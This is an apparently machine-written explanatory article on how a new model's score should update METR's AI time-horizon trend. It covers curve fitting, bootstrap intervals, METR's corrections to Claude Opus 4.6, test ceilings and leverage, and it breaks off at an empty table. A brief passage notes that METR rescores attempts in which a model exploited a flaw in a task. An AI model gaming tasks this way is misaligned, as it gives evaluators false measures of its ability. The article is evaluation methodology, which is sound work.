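# How far the newest result should move an AI capability trend

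## What a capability trend line is and how a new model joins it

A capability trend line is a line through the scores of successive AI models, plotted by release date. Its slope measures the pace of progress, and forecasters extend the line to estimate when models will reach a given level of ability. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, by convention 50%. People usually quote the trend's doubling time, which is how long the time horizon takes to double.

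New models are added to the chart one or two at a time, and one near the top tends to prompt people to recalculate the trend. On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current estimates. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* compared the new model's horizon, which it took as 870 minutes, with 394 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It took the gap between the two models as 56 days and announced a "local doubling time" of 49 days. The arithmetic is correct, since going from 394 to 870 is 1.14 doublings and 56 divided by 1.14 is 49. The same post also put the doubling time since the start of 2024 at about 100 days and an "instantaneous" one at about 77. By 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) was describing a tech world that seemed to follow each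 update to one graph closely.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and two days later Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster on its staff, gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 the blog had used. If GPT-5.2's horizon is unchanged, that revision alone lengthens the doubling time from 49 days to 64. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally either, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Even so, the measurement made Cotra's January forecast, a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, look much too low by early March.

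Half a year earlier, a single result had moved readers the other way. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, shared METR's score for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the forum LessWrong: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. One reader replied that the 80% figure was strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Two weeks after METR published the score, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not by much.

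### From test results to a time horizon

METR's method has two stages, and a new model passes through both. The first turns a record of successes and failures into one horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

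The model then works through the suite inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. It gets several attempts at each task: about eight in the original study, six in METR's later practice. METR's reviewers look for attempts in which the model earned the score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and rescore them where necessary. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Every attempt ends up as a success or a failure, and METR fits this curve to the results:

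p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the probability that the model completes it. Fitting the curve to the observed successes and failures gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5's two scores determine its curve. A success rate of 80% requires β(log h − log t) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. With h at 137 minutes and t at 25, β is about 0.81. On this curve, the model completes a one-hour task about two times in three and an eight-hour task about one time in four. Because success declines gradually as tasks get longer, a model with a two-hour horizon still fails many half-hour tasks.

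The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them. On tasks it completes, an AI agent is typically several times faster than a person. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, not the model's chance of success on each one. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model, and a horizon depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite. Most of those tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

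### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, each model becomes a point on a chart. Its height is the logarithm of the model's horizon, and its horizontal position is the date the developer first announced the model, regardless of when METR measured it. The headline trend is fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that had the highest score on this measure when they were released. Other models may still appear on the chart, but they don't affect the fit.

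The line itself is an ordinary least squares regression:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

The gap between a measured value and the fitted line is the residual. With base-2 logarithms, the residual is measured in doublings, so a model with a residual of +1 has twice the horizon that the line gives for its date, and one at −1 has half. The least-squares fit uses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. When a new frontier model arrives, the analyst adds its dot and solves for a and b again. This calculation still uses every earlier dot, whereas the blog's figure of 49 days uses only two dots.

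The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. A doubling time of 207 days, for example, corresponds to a slope of 365/207, or 1.76 doublings a year, which means horizons grow by a factor of 2^1.76, or 3.4, each year. Slopes are safer to compare than doubling times, because equal changes in slope produce unequal changes in doubling time. Adding half a doubling a year to a slope of 1.76 cuts the doubling time from 207 days to about 161, while adding the same amount to a slope of 3.33 cuts it only from 110 days to 95.

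Errors that all models share largely cancel out of the slope. If METR's human testers were slow enough to double every horizon on the chart, each dot would sit one doubling too high and the line would move up with them, but b would not change. Kwa and colleagues similarly trusted the slope more than any one model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimate for every model together. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors called the slope one of the most important numbers the project had to estimate, ahead of any particular model's exact horizon. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through both stages and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while individual horizons could shift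 by a factor of more than two.

An error in the newest dot alone, however, does not cancel out. It changes the slope in proportion to how strongly that dot influences the line.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

The horizons in the original study run from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), which is 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis 25 centimetres tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit less than a tenth of a millimetre from the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 2 minutes to 4 minutes takes as much room as the step from 2 hours to 4 hours. It also suits the errors, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly a factor of two in either direction, whatever the horizon's size.

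Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential and appears as a straight line on this scale. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential and the line bends upwards. Suppose one doubling takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in under six years, which never happens with exponential growth. According to the later note for METR, there is a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite horizon, and that growth must therefore turn superexponential at some point, though there is little data on how sharply.

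METR draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which represents exponential growth, because an exponential fitted the data best. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fitted much better than growth by a constant number of minutes per year, and also better than a hyperbola, one kind of superexponential curve. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small differences between measurements would change the curve's estimated ceiling enormously.

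The scale treats every doubling as an equal amount of progress, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that doublings are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian let data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises at a fairly steady rate with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the trend's steepness where models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range may come from the scale itself. The frontier has since moved far above 30 minutes, so this matters more for the older points than for the newest.

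Some trend lines don't need a logarithm. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale for comparing models over time. Its units are points, which have no meaning outside the index. The trend is a straight line on an ordinary axis, with a slope in points per year, so it has no doubling time, and a model's residual is a number of points. The slope can be used to convert a gap in points into time. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) does this for the AECI, a related index for Anthropic's models, and treats gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points as three weeks of progress at that index's trend of 29 points a year.

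### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted the original trend line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They computed the interval by bootstrap, randomly redrawing the tasks and attempts 10,000 times, recalculating the doubling time each time, and measuring how much the results varied.

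The first and last points in the series give a rough check on the doubling time. The rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or about one every six months. The regression gives a longer doubling time partly because o3, the newest model in the first version of the chart, lies above the line. Kwa and colleagues put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at 0.006 and suggested that the trend in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster.

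*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's series on 20 November 2026. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend is firmest for work that a computer can check, and the models did badly on some of the new tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

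The founding 2025 paper's doubling time of seven months and the newer figure of 3.6 months come from different sets of tasks, and a doubling time also depends on how far back the trend line starts, so the two figures don't establish that progress has doubled in speed. Both news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper reported seven. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR (2026) obtained in January for models released since 2023. The same release gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Compared with 131 days, 3.6 months (about 110 days) is a modest acceleration.

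Updating the trend with the next model's horizon therefore takes more than dividing days by doublings. The update also depends on whether the horizon estimate is accurate, since the interval for a model like Opus 4.6 can span a factor of twelve. If the estimate is accurate, the remaining questions are how far one point at the end of the chart can tilt a line that must also pass near all the earlier points, and whether a straight line is still the right shape.

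## Checking how accurate the newest measurement is

METR publishes a 95% interval with every horizon, but the interval covers only part of the possible error. Before refitting a trend line, an analyst needs to know how far chance could have moved the new measurement and whether it is more biased than the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case because METR recalculated its horizon in many ways in March 2026.

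### What the bootstrap interval covers

TH1.1, the task suite version METR introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. In its March note, METR describes a three-level bootstrap. The bootstrap picks families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then redraws the tasks within each chosen family and the attempts at each task. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons calculated from these redraws.

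Redrawing whole families keeps the interval from being too narrow. A model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others, so twenty variations on a problem provide much less information than twenty unrelated problems. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four standalone tasks.

The interval therefore shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to build. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty. But every redraw treats the same human completion times as exact, although Fithian found that 29% of them are expert judgments rather than valid timed attempts. Every redraw also fits the same kind of curve, so the interval doesn't include any error from that curve having the wrong shape.

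The redraws also reuse attempts that the model made in one scaffold, under one limit on time and text. METR chooses the scaffold by trying the model on a small set of development tasks and fixing failures unrelated to its ability. Redrawing the same attempts can't show whether a better scaffold would have let the model finish more tasks. The effect of the scaffold may be small, since METR has run models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds.

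### Turning an interval into a standard deviation

The trend line is a regression on the logarithm of the horizon, so the error needs to be in doublings as well. A 95% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the middle, or 3.92 in total. The standard deviation is therefore

s = log₂(upper end / lower end) / 3.92

METR's TH1.1 estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 4.29 times the lower end, or 2.10 doublings. Dividing by 3.92, the width of a normal 95% interval in standard deviations, gives a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. An error of one standard deviation would multiply or divide the horizon by about 1.45.

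On the original suite, the same model's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which gives 0.89 doublings. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR about that estimate, had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

For Opus 4.6, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours gives a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, but the interval is far from symmetric. The estimate of 12 hours is 1.2 doublings above the lower end and 2.5 doublings below the upper end. A normal distribution centred on 12 hours with this standard deviation would have a 95% range of about 3.4 to 42 hours. That range includes horizons below 5.3 hours, which are unlikely under the bootstrap, and leaves out horizons between 42 and 66 hours, which are within the bootstrap interval. An analyst can avoid this by using separate standard deviations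 for each side, about 0.6 downwards and 1.25 upwards, or by using the redrawn horizons directly.

Either way, the result still depends on treating the human times as exact. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. That would raise the standard deviation for Opus 4.5 only modestly, from 0.54 to about 0.61. Bias in the human times is a larger problem because it moves the middle of the interval as well as its ends.

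### Why the estimate for Opus 4.6 kept falling

METR's correction of 3 March 2026 lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake concerned regularization, a technique that penalizes large parameter values. METR's program should have chosen the h and β that maximized the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve agrees with the observed successes and failures. Instead it maximized

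C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The penalty favoured small values of β and so made every curve a little too flat.

A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer 50% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has many tasks of about that length, so the curve must pass close to this point. If β is 0.8, the curve drops to 50% at 5.7 hours. If β is 0.6, it drops to 50% at about 10 hours. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and flattening the curve moves the 50% point towards shorter tasks instead. The mistake thus lengthened the horizons of the strongest models and tended to shorten those of the weakest. METR's correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The program still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

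#### Failures on very short tasks

Even without the penalty, the curve for Opus 4.6 may be too flat, because the model sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy. If a curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, about as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted 50% chance. The program can reduce this loss by lowering β, so that the curve predicts a few more failures on short tasks. But a lower β also makes the curve fall more slowly for long tasks, where the suite has few tasks to constrain it and none longer than 30 hours.

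METR tested how failures on easy tasks affect the estimate by recalculating Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Failing easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's 50% horizon. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because that horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

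METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. One multiplied every predicted probability of success by 0.995, so that none could exceed 99.5%. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or used local averages instead of a fixed curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

METR compared the alternatives by repeatedly removing one model's results on one task family, fitting the curve to everything else, and predicting the missing results. The most accurate method gave all models the same β. Fithian later repeated the comparison with a broader set of scoring rules, and the shared β beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. The shared β implies a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. This estimate has more support than the official 12 hours because the method behind it predicts unseen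 results better.

#### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training. METR therefore recalculated every horizon using only the private tasks. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, success rates rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. RE-Bench tasks reward repeatedly improving a program's performance, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar tasks elsewhere.

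METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate. If so, the 40% fall is more a reason to worry about sample size than about cheating, since a handful of tasks of one kind moved the horizon by 0.74 doublings. In principle, the bootstrap interval already covers this kind of variation, because some redraws leave out the RE-Bench families. An analyst who excludes the public tasks and also keeps the full interval partly counts the same uncertainty twice.

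#### Noisy task lengths

METR also estimated how far its human times might be from the true length of each task. It compared repeated attempts at the same task, and compared estimates with timed attempts for tasks that had both. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many long tasks have only an estimate.

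*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of a task that its author wrote in an easy and a hard version. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

Random errors in estimates of task length tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Very long tasks are rare, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that was overestimated than a longer one that was underestimated. A model that solves several such tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

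METR's first check was to cap every task length at eight hours. The horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't account for the long horizons.

It then applied a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more and see what happens. METR created 200 copies of the data at each of several noise levels, recalculated the horizon for each copy, and fitted the equation

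noisy horizon / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, with λ = 1 equal to the amount already in the data. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for data with no noise. For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45, so the corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes × e^(−0.45), or 7 hours 38 minutes.

This correction is very uncertain because it extends a pattern beyond the available data. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the simulated horizons ranged from unchanged to 150% longer. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

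#### What the corrections add up to

The table compares each estimate with the corrected official figure.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| First published, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours | +0.28 |
| After the regularization fix | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours | −0.4 |
| Same β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | −0.5 |
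| SIMEX correction for noisy lengths | 7 h 38 min | −0.65 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.74 |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | −1.17 |

Adding all these reductions together would be wrong because they overlap. With the same β for all models, SIMEX lowers the horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, compared with 36% under the standard method. Noisy task lengths therefore seem to lower the horizon mostly by flattening the curve, which a shared β largely prevents. SIMEX narrows the gap between the two methods' estimates from more than three hours to within 15 minutes.

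All the estimates in the table lie inside the bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is barely inside. The interval was wide enough, but its centre was probably too high. For a trend fit, about 8 hours is easier to defend than 12, because both a shared β and a correction for noise support it, and because it still includes the public tasks, which METR had no good reason to reject.

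### How few tasks can decide a horizon

The problem of small samples predates Opus 4.6. In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models' time horizons had risen through the range of one to four hours that year, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. Six of the 14 took between two and four hours, and most of those six were cybersecurity contests.

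The post used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much this could matter. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed every task in the two-to-four-hour group, which pulled the whole curve down. The post suggested that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. If so, the horizon partly reflected a decision about one subject. The topics were also public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, even without meaning to influence METR's chart. Restricting the calculation to private tasks would not reveal this, because those tasks cover the same subjects.

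The post also argued that the exponential trend might follow almost automatically from the logistic curve. Its author could reproduce the trend using only each model's overall accuracy and a constant β of 0.7, without knowing which tasks a model had solved.

A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve was not responsible for the exponential trend. When the employee replaced it with a crude straight-line fit, horizons still grew exponentially, though some of the error bars became huge. The employee thought this was because METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter used no overall curve and estimated each model's success rate at a given length only from tasks close to that length. The intervals were somewhat wider, but the trend was similar.

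This reply settles the question for the long-run trend, which covers so many doublings that large errors in individual horizons hardly matter, but not for the newest model. One commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% overall and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon. Five percentage points on a suite of 170 tasks is eight or nine tasks, so each additional task solved raised the horizon by more than a tenth of a doubling on average.

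Another reader compared Opus 4.5's success rates for each group of task lengths with those of earlier Claude models. The horizon was about four and a half months ahead of the trend, but the success rates suggested a lead of only one or two months. The reader attributed much of the difference to the curve fitting. The comparison was rough and done by eye, but anyone can repeat it for a new model in a few minutes with METR's public data. If the horizon jumps while the success rates at each task length rise only slightly, the jump probably depends on the fitted curve.

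### Which errors cancel out

The formula for the least-squares slope shows why errors shared by all models cancel out:

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a model's release date, x̄ is the average release date, and yᵢ is the logarithm of the model's horizon. If every horizon is too high by c doublings, the top of the fraction grows by c × Σ(xᵢ − x̄). Differences from an average add up to zero, so b stays the same. If only the newest horizon is too high, the top grows by c × (x_newest − x̄). No other term cancels this increase, and the newest model is further from the average date than any other recent one.

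Many choices about human times fall into the harmless group. For example, using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would make the averages about 25% longer. As METR notes, consistency matters more here than the choice of convention.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, larger changes also left the doubling time nearly unchanged. But a systematic error as big as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings.

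Failed human attempts are an example of this cancellation. METR leaves them out of its averages because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone works for eight hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than eight hours. When ErnestScribbler included such attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%, depending on the model. All the models share an increase of 28%, or 0.36 doublings, which doesn't change the slope of the trend. Only the remaining difference between models, at most 0.2 doublings, can change it. The correction also raises the horizon of Opus 4.6, so not all the adjustments to that model lower its result.

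Errors that grow with task length are more likely to distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the true trend would be steeper than the chart shows. METR's Tom Cunningham also raised the concern that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts. A consistent error in estimating how long those tasks take would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

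Such an error would have a limited effect on the long-run slope, because METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily from zero for the shortest tasks to one doubling for the longest, it would change the slope by only about 7.5%. But if it affected only tasks longer than eight hours, it would change only the newest models' horizons.

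Most of the corrections to Opus 4.6 are of this damaging kind. The official estimates put it 1.17 doublings above Opus 4.5. With only the private tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, while estimates for other models generally move by no more than 10%. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 then shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6 doublings, so at least about half of the apparent jump depends on the public tasks.

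Models also share some of the chance error from the choice of tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. METR's bootstrap doesn't capture this, because it draws a fresh set of tasks for each model. An analyst can instead draw one set of tasks, recalculate every model's horizon on it, refit the trend, and repeat. The spread of the resulting slopes reflects only the errors that don't cancel.

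### When a model reaches the top of the test

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. This limit is a test ceiling, a difficulty above which the suite has too few tasks to measure a model.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. There were already few of these for Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When few such tasks remain, the estimated horizon depends increasingly on the slope of the curve at shorter lengths, and a few failures on trivial tasks can change that slope. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length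 of the longest task in the suite.

A result above the ceiling still shows that the model did better than the suite could measure. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, if a bathroom scale stops at 150 kilograms, it can show that a heavier person weighs at least that much, but not how much more.

Ordinary least squares has no way to represent "at least 16 hours", but maximum likelihood does. For a given trend line, let μ be the predicted logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date, and let s be the standard deviation of measurements around the line. A model with a usable horizon y contributes the normal density at y, which is highest when the line passes through the point. A censored model contributes the probability of a measurement above the ceiling:

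P = 1 − Φ((log₂ 16 − μ) / s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ is the logarithm of a horizon in hours. The analyst multiplies the contributions of all the models and chooses the line with the highest product. Statistical software offers this method as censored, or Tobit, regression.

Suppose s is 0.9 doublings, close to the value for Opus 4.6. If a line predicts 8 hours for the new model, the probability of a measurement above 16 hours is 13%. The probability rises to 87% if the line predicts 32 hours, and to 99% if it predicts 64. The censored observation therefore favours 32 hours over 8 by more than six to one, but hardly distinguishes between 32 and 64.

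If the ceiling is entered as an exact value of 16 hours, lines that predict 8 hours and 32 hours look equally good, since each is one doubling away, and a line that predicts 64 hours looks about six times worse. If the model's true horizon is well above 16 hours, this makes progress look slower than it is.

If the analyst uses the value from the fitted curve, say 40 hours, least squares would give it the same weight as a well-measured horizon from 2024, although the suite isn't precise enough to distinguish 40 hours from 20 or 80. Leaving the model out is also a problem, because the analyst would be excluding it for its high score, and a fit that omits the best results will tend to underestimate the trend.

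The lower bound may also be too high, because the formula allows for random error but not for a curve that is too flat, which consistently lengthens the measured horizons of strong models. If the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 applied equally to Mythos Preview, a measurement of 16 hours would correspond to a true horizon of about 10 hours. An analyst who accepts that correction should lower the bound, and can run the fit with both values to see whether the choice matters. Often it won't, because a line that already predicts a horizon far above 16 hours will hardly move with either value.

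The longer tasks in the November 2026 update raised the ceiling, but Newsroom America reported that the lengths of these tasks are estimates. If they are as noisy as METR's earlier estimates, fewer results will exceed the ceiling, but the human times behind the longest horizons will be more uncertain.

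## Working out how far one point can tilt the line

The estimates for Opus 4.6 range from about 5 to 14.5 hours. Choosing one estimate over another hardly moves the trend line in a long series of models, but in a short series it can determine whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down.

### Leverage

A least-squares line always passes through the average date x̄ and the average score ȳ, so its height at any date x is ȳ + b(x − x̄). Suppose the newest model's score rises by one doubling and nothing else changes. With n models in the fit, ȳ rises by 1/n. The slope b rises by (x_new − x̄)/Sxx, where Sxx is short for Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², the bottom of the slope formula. At the newest model's own date, the line therefore rises by

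L = 1/n + (x_new − x̄)²/Sxx

This quantity is the model's leverage. If L is 0.6, raising the model's score by one doubling raises the line at that date by 0.6 doublings. The formula uses dates but not scores, so an analyst can calculate a model's leverage on the day it is announced, before METR tests the model.

The 1/n term is the same for every model. The other term grows with the square of a model's distance from the average date, so the newest and oldest models have the most leverage. In a straight-line fit, the leverages of all the models add up to 2 because the fit estimates two numbers, a and b.

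If n models are evenly spaced d years apart, the last one has a leverage of (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)). Raising its score by δ doublings changes the slope by 6δ/(d·n(n + 1)). The last column below uses d = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

| Models in the fit | Leverage of the last one | Change in slope if its score rises by one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 doublings a year |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.27 doublings a year |
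| 20 | 0.19 | 0.07 doublings a year |

Going from 10 models to 20 roughly halves the leverage but cuts the change in slope by almost three quarters, because the longer series also covers more time. Packing more models into the same period helps less. Ten models at this spacing span 1.8 years, and with 19 models over the same 1.8 years, the slope would still change by 0.16 doublings a year.

The newest model has more leverage when it comes after a long gap. If the last of the ten models came after a gap three times the usual length, its leverage would be 0.48 instead of 0.35. Such gaps can arise because METR doesn't measure every release. After the May 2026 update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

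The original METR series has the opposite shape, with a few early models spread over several years and a cluster at the end. Based on the release dates of the 12 frontier models that Kwa and colleagues used, the newest model, o3, has a leverage of about 0.15, compared with about 0.53 for GPT-2. An error of one doubling in o3's score would change the slope by 0.04 doublings a year, which would change the 207-day doubling time by less than five days.

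Errors in the oldest scores also tilt the line, but in the opposite direction, so lowering those scores makes it steeper. When METR moved to TH1.1, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, which contributed to the faster trend it found for models released since 2023.

### Why the newest point looks closer to the line than it is

A new score with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its distance from that line is a misleading check on the score.

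Suppose the analyst first fits the line to the earlier models only, then adds the new model exactly on that line. The line doesn't move, because it already fits the new point perfectly. Now the analyst raises the point to its real score, G doublings above the earlier line. The line at that date rises by L × G, so the remaining residual is

residual = (1 − L) × G

With a leverage of 0.58, a model one doubling above the earlier trend has a residual of only 0.42 doublings after the refit. The refit removes more than half of the gap, whether the gap came from a real advance or a faulty measurement. The analyst should therefore calculate G, the gap from the earlier trend, either by leaving the model out of the fit or by dividing its ordinary residual by 1 − L. In the long METR series, o3's leverage is 0.15, so its ordinary residual is close to G.

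Leverage and the gap together determine influence, which is how much the fit actually changes. A model exactly on the earlier line has no influence, however high its leverage. Statisticians have several measures of influence. DFBETA is the change in one coefficient when a point enters the fit, and for the slope it is

DFBETA = G × (x_new − x̄)/Sxx

Here x̄ and Sxx include the new model. This measure is the most useful for a trend line because it gives the change directly in doublings per year.

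Cook's distance, which the American statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, combines the changes in all the fitted values. For a straight line it is

D = (residual² / 2s²) × L/(1 − L)²

where s² is the variance of the scores around the refitted line. A common rule of thumb is to look closely at any point with a D above 1. But D compares the change with the scatter of the data and covers only the dates already on the chart. A model with a modest D can still change a forecast by a lot.

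### One model, five scores

A short series shows the size of these effects. METR gives TH1.1 horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Opus 4.5. The last three came out 51, 164 and 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A line through these four models has a slope of 3.03 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 120 days.

Opus 4.6 came out on day 346. The average date of the five models is day 166.8 and Sxx is 84,631, so its leverage is

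1/5 + 179.2²/84,631 = 0.58

Each doubling between its score and the earlier line changes the slope by 0.77 doublings a year, about a quarter of the original slope.

The table shows how the line changes under five of the estimates for Opus 4.6. The other four horizons stay fixed for illustration, although METR's March correction and its recalculation on private tasks also changed other models' results somewhat. The series leaves out several models, including GPT-5.2.

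| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Gap from the earlier line, in doublings | DFBETA, in doublings a year | Doubling time after the refit | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
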